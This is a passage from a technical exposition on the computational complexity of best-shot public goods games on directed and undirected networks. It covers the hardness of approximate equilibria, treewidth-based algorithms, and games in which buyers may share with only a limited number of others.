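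They also improve it when nobody has more than k predecessors. Then q_i is at least a^k, so a player who should abstain loses at most (1 − a)(p − a^k). The two limits are now equal when a² + (1 − a)a^k = p. At p = 1/2, the errors for the two kinds of equilibrium compare as follows:

| Most predecessors | Well-supported: error reached | ε-Nash: error reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.058 |
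| 3 | 0.182 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.141 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.146 |

From the second row on, the errors in the middle column are the lowest that a fast algorithm can guarantee, unless PPAD is easy. Nobody has shown this for the right-hand column. Do Dinh and Hollender end their paper with open questions, the first of which is whether a tight bound exists for ε-Nash equilibria.

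Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, such as ε = 0.003 at p = 1/2, even if no player has more than five predecessors. In any 0.003-Nash equilibrium of such a network, a player whose two actions differ in payoff by more than 0.12 takes the worse one with probability at most 0.003/0.12 = 0.025. We change this probability to 0 for every such player. Each q_i is a product of at most five factors, so it changes by at most 5 × 0.025 = 0.125. For players who still randomize, the payoff difference was at most 0.12, so it is now at most 0.245. The result is a 0.245-well-supported equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find because the threshold for five predecessors is about 0.255.

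This leaves a wide gap between 0.003 and 0.117 for networks with at most five predecessors. The rounding argument is crude, so a construction designed directly for ε-Nash equilibria could probably raise the lower figure.

The same approach works for the divisible game, where a player's best response is to top up its predecessors' contributions to a total of 1. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos measure the error as the distance between a player's contribution and its best response. When no player has more than two predecessors, they let every player whose contribution isn't forced give 2/5. Such a player has one or two predecessors who also give 2/5, so its best response is 3/5 or 1/5, and the error is 1/5 either way. With any number of predecessors, contributions of 1/3 give an error of at most 1/3, because the best response is 2/3, 1/3 or 0.

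### When some players may fail

So far, we have required every player to play close to a best response. We could instead require this of most players and allow the rest to be far off. This could make the problem much easier, because in the hardness proofs a single player who is far from a best response can break a gate on which the whole circuit depends.

For NP, the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem deals with this kind of relaxation. It implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least some constant fraction of the clauses. PPAD has no direct counterpart to the second kind of formula, because a generalized circuit always has values that satisfy all its gates. We can still ask whether it is hard to find values that satisfy almost all of the gates.

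Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, was the first to use PCP techniques in a translation between problems inside PPAD. He proved that, for some constants ε and δ, finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even when a fraction δ of the players may gain more than ε by switching. But as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, his games are "succinct", meaning that a short program computes the payoffs. They needn't be networks in which each player depends on only a few others.

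Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that networks of the latter kind are hard too. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture says that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to solve a generalized circuit even when a fraction δ of the gates may fail completely and the rest may be off by ε. The original conjecture also requires a quasilinear translation, which turns an End-of-Line problem of size N into a circuit of size at most N times a power of log N.

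OpenAI released a proof of this stronger form in October 2026, produced by an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists the manuscript as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Results that earlier papers derived from the conjecture now depend on this manuscript.

One of these results leads to the best-shot game. Deligkas and colleagues prove in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) that the conjecture is true if and only if, for some constant δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates in Pure-Circuit. This holds even if every node is an input to exactly one gate. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) assumes the conjecture and uses this version of it to show that threshold games stay hard when a small fraction of the players may violate their conditions,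 even if no player has more than two predecessors.

The gadgets of Do Dinh and Hollender extend this to the best-shot game. With p = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, l = 1 is enough and no player needs more than two predecessors. We can assign each player to the gate it helps build. A NOR gate then has one player (its output), and a PURIFY gate has six (c_1, c_2, c_3, d and the outputs v and w). The proof that a gate works uses only the conditions on that gate's own players, so a player who is far from a best response spoils at most one gate.

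These circuits have as many NOR gates as PURIFY gates, because the total number of outputs must equal the total number of inputs, so gates average 3.5 players each. If at most a fraction δ/3.5 of the players fail, at most a fraction δ of the gates fail. So, given the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which all but some positive constant fraction of the players meet the well-supported condition with ε = 0.1. With larger gadgets, the same argument works for every price p and every constant ε below both p and 1 − p, but the fraction of players that may fail shrinks as l grows.

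Nobody has found a specific δ for which the problem is hard, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give upper limits. There is a fast algorithm for Pure-Circuit instances where each node is an input to one gate if more than 1/8 of the gates may fail. For generalized circuits, the limit is 1/5. Because of the 1/8 limit, the argument with 3.5 players per gate can't prove hardness when more than 1/28 of the players, or about 3.6%, may fail, unless PPAD is easy.

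They also have an algorithm for the game itself when nobody has more than two predecessors. In a large network, it satisfies all but about a quarter of the players. The algorithm first sets aside some players so that the rest fall into strongly connected groups of at most about log₂ n members. It gives the players set aside arbitrary actions, then solves the groups one at a time, starting with those that borrow from no other group. Each group is small enough for the algorithm to try every combination of suitably rounded probabilities. Later groups don't lend to earlier ones, so only the players set aside can end up far from a best response.

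The number of players set aside is at most a quarter of those with two predecessors, plus a term that shrinks very slowly as a fraction of n. In a network of a million players, this second term can be 20% of the players. If every player in such a network has two predecessors, the guarantee covers only 55% of them, although the algorithm may do better on a particular network. For the best-shot game, one could replace the rounded probabilities with the linear conditions on exponents and try every assignment of roles within a group. The players who aren't set aside would then play exact best responses.

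Finding a profile with a sufficiently small average loss is also PPAD-hard, even though such a profile may leave some players very badly off. By the rounding argument for ε-Nash equilibria, there are constants ε and ρ for which it is PPAD-hard to find a profile where at most a fraction ρ of the players lose more than ε. Any profile with an average loss of at most ρε meets this condition, because if more than a fraction ρ of the players lost more than ε, the average would exceed ρε.

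Because OpenAI's translation is quasilinear, it also has implications for running time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) combines the conjecture with the assumption that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. Together they imply that satisfying all but a small fraction of the players takes nearly exponential time in some two-action games where each player interacts with at most three others. As Deng and colleagues explain, the recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude against the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't directly contradict the End-of-Line assumption, because their algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which the assumption already allows.

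Deng and colleagues show that general games with a fixed number of players and a full table of payoffs between 0 and 1 can stay hard at larger errors. Under the same assumption about End-of-Line, if the fixed number of players is large enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that even 1% of the players are within 0.99 of their best payoff. The best-shot game is never that hard, because buying with probability 1 − √p after elimination brings every player within 4/27 of their best payoff.

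## On which networks is there a fast algorithm?

The hardness proofs need networks in which many loops interlock. If a network is close enough to a tree, as measured by its treewidth, one fast algorithm can approximate a mixed equilibrium to within any fixed error, and another can decide whether a pure one exists.

### Treewidth

To find a network's treewidth, we put its players into overlapping groups, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. Every player must be in at least one bag, any two neighbors must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given player must form one connected piece of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the number of players in its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. The direction of the network's arcs doesn't affect its treewidth.

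A path of four players has treewidth 1, because the bags {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} in a row are enough. Any other tree also has treewidth 1, with one bag per link. For a ring of five players, we can keep player 1 in every bag while going around, which gives {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5}. Every ring has treewidth 2. A complete network of n players has treewidth n − 1, because one bag has to contain all the players.

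Treewidth can be large even if everyone has few neighbors. In a 30 × 30 street grid nobody has more than four neighbors, but the treewidth is 30.

Bags are useful because they cut the network into parts. In the ring of five, players 1 and 3 separate player 2 from players 4 and 5. Once we know what 1 and 3 do, player 2 has no further effect on 4 and 5. So an algorithm can work through the bags one at a time and drop each player after processing all its neighbors.

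### Rounding to a grid

Papadimitriou and Peng use bags to approximate mixed equilibria. They work with the threshold game, in which a player's number depends on whether its predecessors' numbers sum to less or more than 1/2. A player's number can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, so the algorithm considers only multiples of a small step δ. They first prove that some ε-approximate equilibrium uses only these multiples.

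If every number in an exact equilibrium is rounded to a multiple of δ, the sum over a player's d predecessors changes by at most dδ, so a step of ε/d is small enough. Papadimitriou and Peng use ε/2d. This makes the grid very fine when a player has thousands of predecessors, so they also round at random. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.37 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.37, and when many numbers are added, most of the rounding errors cancel.

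If the step is small enough, the chance that a given player's sum moves by more than ε is at most about 1/n². The chance that this happens to any of the n players is then at most about 1/n, so at least one way of rounding keeps every player's sum within ε of its original value. Rounding doesn't change numbers that are exactly 0 or 1, so players with a clear preference still follow it. This argument shows that the grid contains an approximate equilibrium for the algorithm to find, but the algorithm itself does no rounding.

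Papadimitriou and Peng state that a step of ε/(16 ln n) is small enough, but their calculation drops a factor of ε. Suppose n is a million, ε = 0.01, and a player has about 22,000 predecessors whose numbers, each half a step, add up to 1/2. The rounded sum then has a standard deviation of 0.0034, so it is off by more than ε about 0.3% of the time, which is too often for a bound that must hold for a million players. The same argument works with a step of about ε²/(3 ln n), and their theorem still holds with this change.

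### Filling in the tables

The algorithm works upward from the leaves of the tree of bags, making a table for each bag. Each entry in the table specifies, for every player in the bag, the player's number and the sum of the numbers of those predecessors that the algorithm has already left behind. The algorithm marks an entry "possible" if some choice of numbers for the players left behind produces these sums and meets all of those players' conditions.

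- When a player joins the bag, its sum starts at 0.
- When a player leaves, the algorithm adds the numbers of its predecessors in the bag to its sum and checks its condition. If the condition holds, the algorithm adds the player's number to the sums of everyone in the bag who can borrow from it. (Papadimitriou and Peng's written rule omits this addition, but their definition of the table requires it.)
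- Where two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm adds each player's two sums, replacing any total above 1 by 1.

At the top, it checks the players in the last bag and then reads the choices back down the tree.

Take the one-way ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1 with ε = 0.1 and a very coarse grid of 0, 1/2 and 1. Everyone has one predecessor, so a player must have 1 if its predecessor has 0, must have 0 if its predecessor has 1, and may have anything if its predecessor has 1/2. Player 1 stays in every bag while 2, 3 and 4 leave in turn. These are the numbers that remain possible:

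| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | What player 5 requires of player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | any | any | any | any | 1/2 is allowed only if player 5 has 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last rows lead to contradictions. In the middle row, player 5 must have 1/2, which requires player 4 to have 1/2, and so on back around the ring. Everyone therefore has 1/2, meaning that each player buys with probability 1 − p, and this is the only equilibrium of an odd ring. The tables are no larger for a ring of 61 players, while trying all combinations would require checking 3^61, or about 10^29.

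### How long it takes

The algorithm finds an ε-well-supported equilibrium in time

poly(n) · min{2d/ε, 16 ln n/ε}^O(w).

Here n is the number of players, d is the largest number of neighbors any player has, and w is the treewidth. "Poly(n)" is a fixed power of n, and O(w) is at most a constant times w. The expression in braces is the number of steps in the grid, and w is in the exponent because a table needs two grid values for each of up to w + 1 players. The finer grid needed for random rounding has fewer than (16 ln n/ε)² steps, so it at most doubles the exponent, which is still O(w).

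For any fixed ε, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if w is at most a constant times log n/log log n, an expression that is only about 5 for a million players. If d is also bounded, w can be as large as a constant times log n. The networks in the hardness proofs have bounded d, so their treewidth must grow faster than log n unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. Papadimitriou and Peng state a similar result for pure equilibria of the divisible game.

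A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical here. With treewidth 2, at most three neighbors per player and ε = 0.1, the grid has 61 values, so a full table for three players has 61^6 (about 52 billion) entries.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou published an approximation scheme for general games on networks in 2006, but its running time grows exponentially with d. In a general game, a player's payoff can depend on which neighbor does what, so their method considers a player and all its neighbors together, which in effect links each player's neighbors to one another. A star with 100 leaves has treewidth 1, but with these extra links it becomes a complete network with treewidth 100. In the threshold game, a player reacts only to the sum of its predecessors' numbers, so the table can store only that sum instead of each predecessor's number.

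### Pure equilibria

For pure equilibria of the best-shot game, the tables are much smaller. Each player in a bag needs only one of three labels: it buys, it abstains and already has a lender who is no longer in the bag, or it abstains and still needs a lender. With treewidth 10, a table has at most 3^11 = 177,147 entries. The problem is therefore easy on directed networks of small treewidth, although it is NP-complete on directed networks in general. If each entry also records the smallest number of buyers needed to achieve it, the same method finds the cheapest equilibrium.

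If players differ in how many buying neighbors they want, the table must also record how many of each player's neighbors are buying, among those the algorithm has finished processing. With treewidth 3 and up to 100 neighbors per player, the number of entries can rise from 81 to 202^4, or about 1.7 billion.

Parameterized complexity theory separates these two kinds of growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · n^c steps, where f can be any computable function but c doesn't depend on k. The three-label method is such an algorithm. An algorithm that takes n^k steps is also polynomial for each fixed k, but it is far slower. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k · n is about a million, while n^k is 10^30. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for finding k points of a network that are all linked to each other.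 Most complexity theorists think that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for finding such points.

Maiti and Dey worked out which parameters help on undirected networks when players may have different benefits and prices:

| Parameter | Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists |
|---|---|
| treewidth | polynomial for each fixed value, but the power of n grows |
| treewidth and most neighbors per player, together | fixed-parameter tractable |
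| most neighbors per player, alone | NP-complete even if everyone has exactly three |
| treedepth | W[1]-hard |
| vertex cover, if nobody is ever indifferent | fixed-parameter tractable |
| number of links to remove to leave a tree | fixed-parameter tractable |
| distance from a complete network | fixed-parameter tractable |
| number of buyers, or number of abstainers | W[2]-hard, which implies W[1]-hard |

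Treedepth is the depth of the shallowest hierarchy in which, of any two neighbors, one is above the other. It is always larger than the treewidth, so hardness for treedepth carries over to treewidth, which explains why the power of n grows in the first row. The hardness holds even for identical players, but in that case their best-response pattern can grow with the network. For any fixed finite pattern, all counts of buying neighbors beyond the last 1 have the same effect, so the number of labels is fixed and small treewidth alone is enough for a fast algorithm.

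A vertex cover is a set of players that includes at least one end of every link. If it has k members, we can try all 2^k patterns of purchases among them. Everyone else has neighbors only in the cover, so if no player is ever indifferent between buying and not buying, each pattern determines their choices. We then check whether the result is an equilibrium. This works on directed networks too.

Some dense networks also have a fast algorithm. A critical clique is a group of players who are all neighbors of each other and have the same neighbors outside the group, and to which no other player can be added. Yang and Wang show that finding a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time if shrinking each critical clique to a point leaves a network without cycles. For example, suppose three groups of 20 live in a row, with everyone linked to their own group and to the groups next to it. The first two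 groups form a complete network of 40, so the treewidth is at least 39, but shrinking the groups leaves a path of three points. Players outside a group care only about how many of its members buy, so an algorithm can record a number from 0 to 20 instead of which of the 20 buy. Trees and complete networks, which Yu and colleagues had handled separately, are special cases.

Yang and Wang's algorithms can also find the pattern of purchases with the highest total payoff, or the one with the highest payoff for the worst-off player, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The same is true when the network's treewidth is bounded.

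### A mistaken shortcut for general games

In 2015, Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen claimed an algorithm for pure equilibria of general games on networks, but Lampis and Lu found in July 2026 that it is wrong (*Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*). The algorithm would have made treewidth nearly as helpful for general games. Its claimed running time was α^O(w) times a fixed power of the size of the payoff tables, where α is the number of actions each player has. Papadimitriou and Peng describe their own tables as somewhat similar to the algorithm's. Lampis and Lu also proved that a correct algorithm with that running time would make a W[1]-hard problem fixed-parameter tractable.

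Their proof starts from the problem of choosing one point from each of k groups so that every two chosen points are linked. With ten groups of 1,000 points, ten players per group spell out the number of the chosen point in binary. For each pair of groups, another player checks whether the two chosen points are linked, and two more players have no stable pair of actions unless the check succeeds. The whole game has 235 players, and the 135 who do the checking form a vertex cover. The proof doesn't contradict Maiti and Dey's result about vertex covers, because the players who spell out the numbers are always indifferent between buying and not buying.

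The checking players need to know which neighbors play 1, not just how many, because the same number of 1s can encode different points. A best-shot player doesn't need this information, so the flaw doesn't affect Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm.

For general games, the obvious method takes about α^((Δ+1)w) steps, where each player's payoff depends on at most Δ others. Lampis and Lu reduce Δ + 1 to 2Δ/3 + 1, rounded down. With two actions, Δ = 3 and w = 5, this lowers the main factor from 2^20 to 2^15. If the bags form a line instead of a branching tree, Δ/2 + 1 is enough, because the algorithm can keep with each player either the neighbors already seen or those still to come, whichever are fewer. The smallest width of such a line is called the pathwidth.

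Lampis and Lu cite earlier work showing that mixed equilibria of general games can be hard to compute even on networks of pathwidth 2. That result relies on general payoffs, so it doesn't show how hard it is to compute exact equilibria of the best-shot game on these networks.

### Which lower bounds survived 2026?

Lower bounds on running times often rest on assumptions about satisfiability. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its stronger form, SETH, in October 2026. SETH says that satisfiability with n variables takes close to 2^n steps when clauses have a fixed but large enough length.

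The W[1]-hardness results are unaffected. They depend on the assumption FPT ≠ W[1], under which W[1]-hard problems aren't fixed-parameter tractable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but the reverse implication isn't known, so the assumption can be true even though the hypothesis is false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the assumption to recover many bounds that used to rest on the hypothesis.

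Lampis and Lu's algorithm for pathwidth is essentially the best possible under pw-SETH, the assumption that no algorithm solves satisfiability in (2 − ε)^pw steps for any ε > 0, where pw is the formula's pathwidth. SETH implies pw-SETH, so the refutation of SETH removed one reason to believe pw-SETH but did not disprove it. Another reason remains. Splitting the long clauses of a formula with n variables into short ones, one clause at a time, gives a formula with pathwidth only slightly above n. If pw-SETH were false, satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length could therefore be solved in about (2 − ε)^n steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that whether this is possible is still open.

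The new algorithms also apply to the game. On a directed network where none of the n players has more than three predecessors, the pure equilibria are the solutions of a formula with one variable per player and at most four literals per clause. The algorithms can count these equilibria in 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, which is less than exponential in n. The saving is mostly theoretical, since log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.7 for a million players, before multiplying by any hidden constant.

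A much larger saving is unlikely. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The translation from formulas to best-shot networks uses only 11 players per clause, so under this hypothesis no algorithm can decide in 2^(n^0.99) steps, for every such network, whether it has a pure equilibrium.

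### What works in practice

The Facebook network that Yu and colleagues used in experiments published in 2020 has 88,234 links among 4,039 people (misprinted as 4,093 in their paper). A network of n people with treewidth w has fewer than wn links, so this one has treewidth at least 22. Even the three-label tables for the best-shot game could then have 3^23 (about 94 billion) entries, and the tables for mixed equilibria would be far too large to use.

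Yu and colleagues instead use a heuristic, a method without a guarantee. It starts from a random pattern of purchases. In each round, it makes several separate runs in which players take turns switching to their best response, then keeps the pattern that minimizes the largest gain any player could make by switching. It stops when it reaches an exact equilibrium, when two successive patterns hardly differ, or after a set number of rounds.

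On the Facebook network, it always ended at or close to an equilibrium. A fairly small share of the players bought when all of them had decreasing steps, but purchases could spread through most of the network when all had increasing steps. Yu and colleagues also tested artificial networks, some with a few very well-connected players and others with tight local clusters and short routes between them. On these networks, they tested only cases where all players had decreasing steps or all had increasing steps.

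All of these networks were undirected. On a directed network, the same kind of switching can continue forever, as it does in the one-way ring of three, so the results may not be as good. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on the directed best-shot game since.

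## What changes when a buyer can share with only a few others?

In the best-shot game, one purchase serves everyone who can borrow from the buyer. But a car has a fixed number of seats, and a streaming service may limit how many people use one account. Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, studied directed networks where each buyer can share with at most k others. With k = 1, a mixed equilibrium is easy to find on every network. With any larger k, finding one is PPAD-hard, as it is without a limit.

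### Naming the beneficiaries

Each buyer also names k of the players it can lend to, or all of them if there are k or fewer. A buyer's payoff is still 1 − p. A player who does not buy gets 1 if at least one buyer names it and 0 otherwise. If no player can lend to more than k others, this is the ordinary best-shot game.

A buyer's payoff doesn't depend on whom it names to share with, so it never gains by naming different players. But it must fill all of its sharing places. If it could leave them empty, "everybody buys and nobody shares" would be a pure equilibrium on every network.

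In a pure equilibrium, no buyer names another buyer, and every abstainer is named by at least one buyer. An arc can now join two buyers, as long as the provider names somebody else. This can create an equilibrium in a game that has none without the limit. Suppose 1 lends to 2, 2 lends to both 3 and 4, and 3 and 4 each lend to 1. Without a limit, if 2 buys, then 3 and 4 abstain, so 1 has to buy and 2 would rather abstain. If 2 abstains, then 3 and 4 buy, so 1 abstains and 2 has to buy. With k = 1, player 2 can buy and name only 3. Player 4 then has to buy and names 1, who abstains, so 2 has nobody to borrow from and has to buy.

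### Undirected networks always have a pure equilibrium

On undirected networks, a pure equilibrium always exists despite limits on sharing, even if the limits differ between players. Gerke, Gutin and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Netflix Games* with a method that also finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. The method picks a player who can share with all its neighbors. If there is none, it deletes some of one player's links until that player qualifies. The chosen player buys and shares with all its remaining neighbors, who do not buy. The method then sets these players aside and repeats the process on the rest of the network. If a later buyer has capacity left over, it also shares with neighbors already assigned not to buy.

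This works because everyone who could have named the first buyer now abstains. On a directed network, a player who can lend to the first buyer may be unable to borrow from them, so that player may buy and name the first buyer.

Being able to share with more people doesn't always reduce the number of buyers. Take the earlier example of two five-leaf stars with a link between their centers:

| Places per buyer | Fewest buyers in a pure equilibrium | Who buys |
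|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10 | all the leaves |
| 5 | 2 | both centers |
| 6 or more | 6 | one center and the other center's leaves |

With four places or fewer, a center that buys must leave out at least one of its leaves. That leaf would then buy and have to name the center, its only neighbor, so the center would stop buying. With five places, both centers can buy, each naming its own leaves and leaving out the other center. With six, a center that buys must also name the other center, so only one of them can buy. Gerke and colleagues use a smaller version of this example. They also prove that after limits rise, the equilibrium with the fewest buyers never has more buyers than the one with the most buyers had before.

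Undirected networks also become harder to analyze when k goes from 1 to 2. *Uniqueness of DP-Nash Subgraphs and D-sets in Capacitated Graphs of Netflix Games* (Gutin, Neary and Yeo, 2020) shows that deciding whether only one set of players can be the buyers in a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time for k = 0 and k = 1. For every larger k, the problem is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment.

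### One place per buyer

Suppose each buyer can share with only one other player (k = 1), and every player has at least one other player they could share with. A pure equilibrium then divides the players into stars. Each star has a player who does not buy at its center, surrounded by one or more buyers who all choose to share with that player. Finding a pure equilibrium therefore means dividing the network into such stars so that every player belongs to exactly one.

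*On spanning galaxies in digraphs* (Gonçalves, Havet and colleagues, 2012) proves that deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete, even on networks without directed cycles. (The paper draws the arcs the other way.) The proof translates logical formulas into networks. A clause player has no predecessors, so it must buy, and it can name only the three players who represent its literals. The one it names must abstain, so an abstaining literal player represents a true literal. The rest of the construction ensures that, for each variable, either the "x" players all abstain and the "not-x" players all buy, or the reverse. The clause player can therefore join a star exactly when its clause is true.

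A cover differs slightly from an equilibrium, because a player who can't lend to anyone may buy in an equilibrium without naming anybody but can't be a buyer in a star. For each such player x, Deligkas and colleagues add two players, u and v, to form the ring x → u → v → x. If x bought, it would have to name u, so u would abstain. Then v would have to buy and name x, who would rather abstain. So x abstains in every pure equilibrium. Then u buys and v abstains, so somebody in the original network has to name x. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete for k = 1.

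The problem becomes easy if every player can reach every other along the arcs. Gonçalves and colleagues proved that such a network has a cover exactly when it contains a group with an even number of players who can all reach each other without leaving the group. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm to search for such a group. It follows that such a network always has a pure equilibrium if its total number of players is even.

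The four-player example shows how this can happen even though both of its cycles have length three. When player 2 names player 3, player 4 is left out and has to buy. Player 4 names player 1, and this breaks the odd cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 because player 1 can abstain whatever player 3 does.

### Two or more places

For every k ≥ 2, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even when all players can reach each other. Deligkas and colleagues prove this by a reduction from an NP-complete problem about committees. A club has m members and several committees of three. Can we choose at most r members so that every committee includes at least one of them?

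The network has a player for each committee and one for each member. It also has k − 1 "fillers" for each committee and k(m − r) "guests". Each committee player can lend to its three members and its own fillers, and each member can lend to all the guests.

Every filler or guest q also gets four helpers. They form a ring q → u → w → q and a path q → s → t, and t can lend to all the committee players. If q bought, it would name both u and s. Then u would abstain, so w would have to buy and name q, who would rather abstain. So q always abstains, which means that u and s buy, and w and t abstain. (With k = 1 this argument fails, because q could buy and name only s.)

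The arcs from t allow every player to reach every other, but t never buys, so the committee players have nobody to borrow from and must buy. Nobody else will name a committee's fillers, so the committee's player uses k − 1 of its k places on them and the last on a member, who then abstains. Each guest needs a member who buys and names it. Since a member can name only k guests, at least m − r members must buy. At most r members therefore abstain, and every committee includes one of them. Conversely, any choice of at most r members that includes one from every committee gives an equilibrium.

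With six members, three committees, r = 2 and k = 2, the network has 64 players: three committee players, six members, three fillers, eight guests and 44 helpers.

### Networks that always have a pure equilibrium

Deligkas and colleagues also give four conditions, each of which guarantees a pure equilibrium when k = 1:

- No player can lend to more than one other, and there are no odd directed cycles.
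- Every strongly connected group with no arcs leaving it either is a single player or contains an even directed cycle.
- There are no directed cycles at all.
- The players form two sides, and every arc goes from one side to the other.

The theorem doesn't restrict k, but its condition about strongly connected groups isn't enough to guarantee a pure equilibrium when k ≥ 2. The networks in the committee proof are strongly connected and contain the even cycle q → s → t → committee player → q, yet some of them have no pure equilibrium.

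The other three conditions guarantee a pure equilibrium for every k. Each rules out odd directed cycles. If every player decides in advance whom it would name and we delete its other arcs, the remaining network still has no odd directed cycles, so the best-shot game on it has a pure equilibrium by Richardson's theorem. This is also an equilibrium of the game with sharing limits, since no buyer gains by naming different players.

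### A mixed equilibrium in linear time

For k = 1, deciding in advance whom to name also leads to a mixed equilibrium. The algorithm of Deligkas and colleagues has three phases:

1. Every player picks one player it can lend to, if there is one. It will name this player whenever it buys.
2. If there is a player whom nobody remaining has picked, it buys for sure and its pick abstains. The algorithm removes both and repeats this step until everyone left has somebody who picked them.
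3. Each remaining player buys with probability 1 − p.

After the second phase, the remaining players form separate one-way rings. Each has made at most one pick and must have been picked by at least one other remaining player, so each makes exactly one pick and is picked exactly once. It is then an equilibrium for each of them to buy with probability 1 − p, as on a one-way ring in the ordinary game. The number of steps is proportional to the total number of players and arcs.

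The one-way rings 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and 1 → 4 → 5 → 1 share player 1. All five players can reach each other, but no group with an even number of players can all reach each other without going outside the group. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium with k = 1.

Only player 1 has a choice of whom to name. Suppose it picks 2. Nobody has picked 4, so 4 buys and 5 abstains. The ring of 1, 2 and 3 remains, and with p = 0.6 each of them buys with probability 0.4:

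| Player | Can borrow from | Names, if it buys | Buys with probability | Chance that nobody names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three players face a chance equal to the price, so they are willing to randomize. Player 4 can't expect anyone to name it, so it does best to buy, and player 5 can rely on player 4. Player 1 could name player 4 instead of player 2, but this wouldn't change its own payoff. So this is an equilibrium.

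The algorithm works no matter whom each player picks. A pure equilibrium requires picks that leave no odd ring at the end, and the pure problem is hard because such picks are hard to find.

If each buyer can share with at most k others, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every k ≥ 2. Do Dinh and Hollender's hardness proof still works on networks where no player has more than two others to share with. The limit has no effect on these networks, so their result for ε-well-supported equilibria carries over unchanged.

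### How many buyers too many?

In a pure equilibrium everybody has access to the good, so the cost to the group depends only on the number of buyers. We can divide this number by the smallest number of buyers who could serve everybody if players followed instructions. The price of stability is this ratio for the pure equilibrium with the fewest buyers, and the price of anarchy is the ratio for the one with the most. For both, we take the largest ratio over all networks that have a pure equilibrium.

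Deligkas and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at least k and at most k + 1/(k + 1). For k = 2, it is between 2 and about 2.33. They conjecture that it is exactly k.

The lower bound comes from trees in which every player except those on the last level can lend to k players on the next level. Elimination makes the root and all the other odd-numbered levels buy. If the number of levels is odd, this includes the large last level. It would be cheaper for the second level to buy as well as the root, because the third level could then abstain, the fourth would buy, and the last would abstain. But the second-level players can borrow from the root and have no reason to buy. With k = 2, the numbers are:

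| Levels | Players | Buyers in the only pure equilibrium | Fewest buyers needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | 11 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 127 | 85 | 43 | 1.98 |

The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that a buyer serves at most itself and k others, so n players need at least n/(k + 1) buyers. This is enough if a sizable share of the players abstain in the cheapest equilibrium. If few abstain, many buyers are naming players whom somebody else already serves. No two of these spare buyers can have an arc between them. Otherwise, one could name the other, who would then stop buying, so the equilibrium would not have been the cheapest. The spare buyers are therefore hard to serve, and even the best arrangement needs many buyers.

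For k = 1, the price of stability is 1. Each buyer serves at most one other player, so we can match every abstainer with a different buyer who names it. The number of abstainers therefore can't exceed the largest number of non-overlapping pairs in which one player can lend to the other. Deligkas and colleagues show that if any pure equilibrium exists, one has this many abstainers. A computer can find this number quickly, and so can also find the fewest buyers possible in an equilibrium, which is NP-hard in the ordinary best-shot game.

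The most expensive equilibrium is harder to find, even with k = 1 on an undirected network. If every player has a neighbor, the players who don't buy in this equilibrium form a smallest set such that everyone else has a neighbor in it. Finding such a set is NP-hard. Gonçalves and colleagues use this connection to show that covering a network with few stars is hard.

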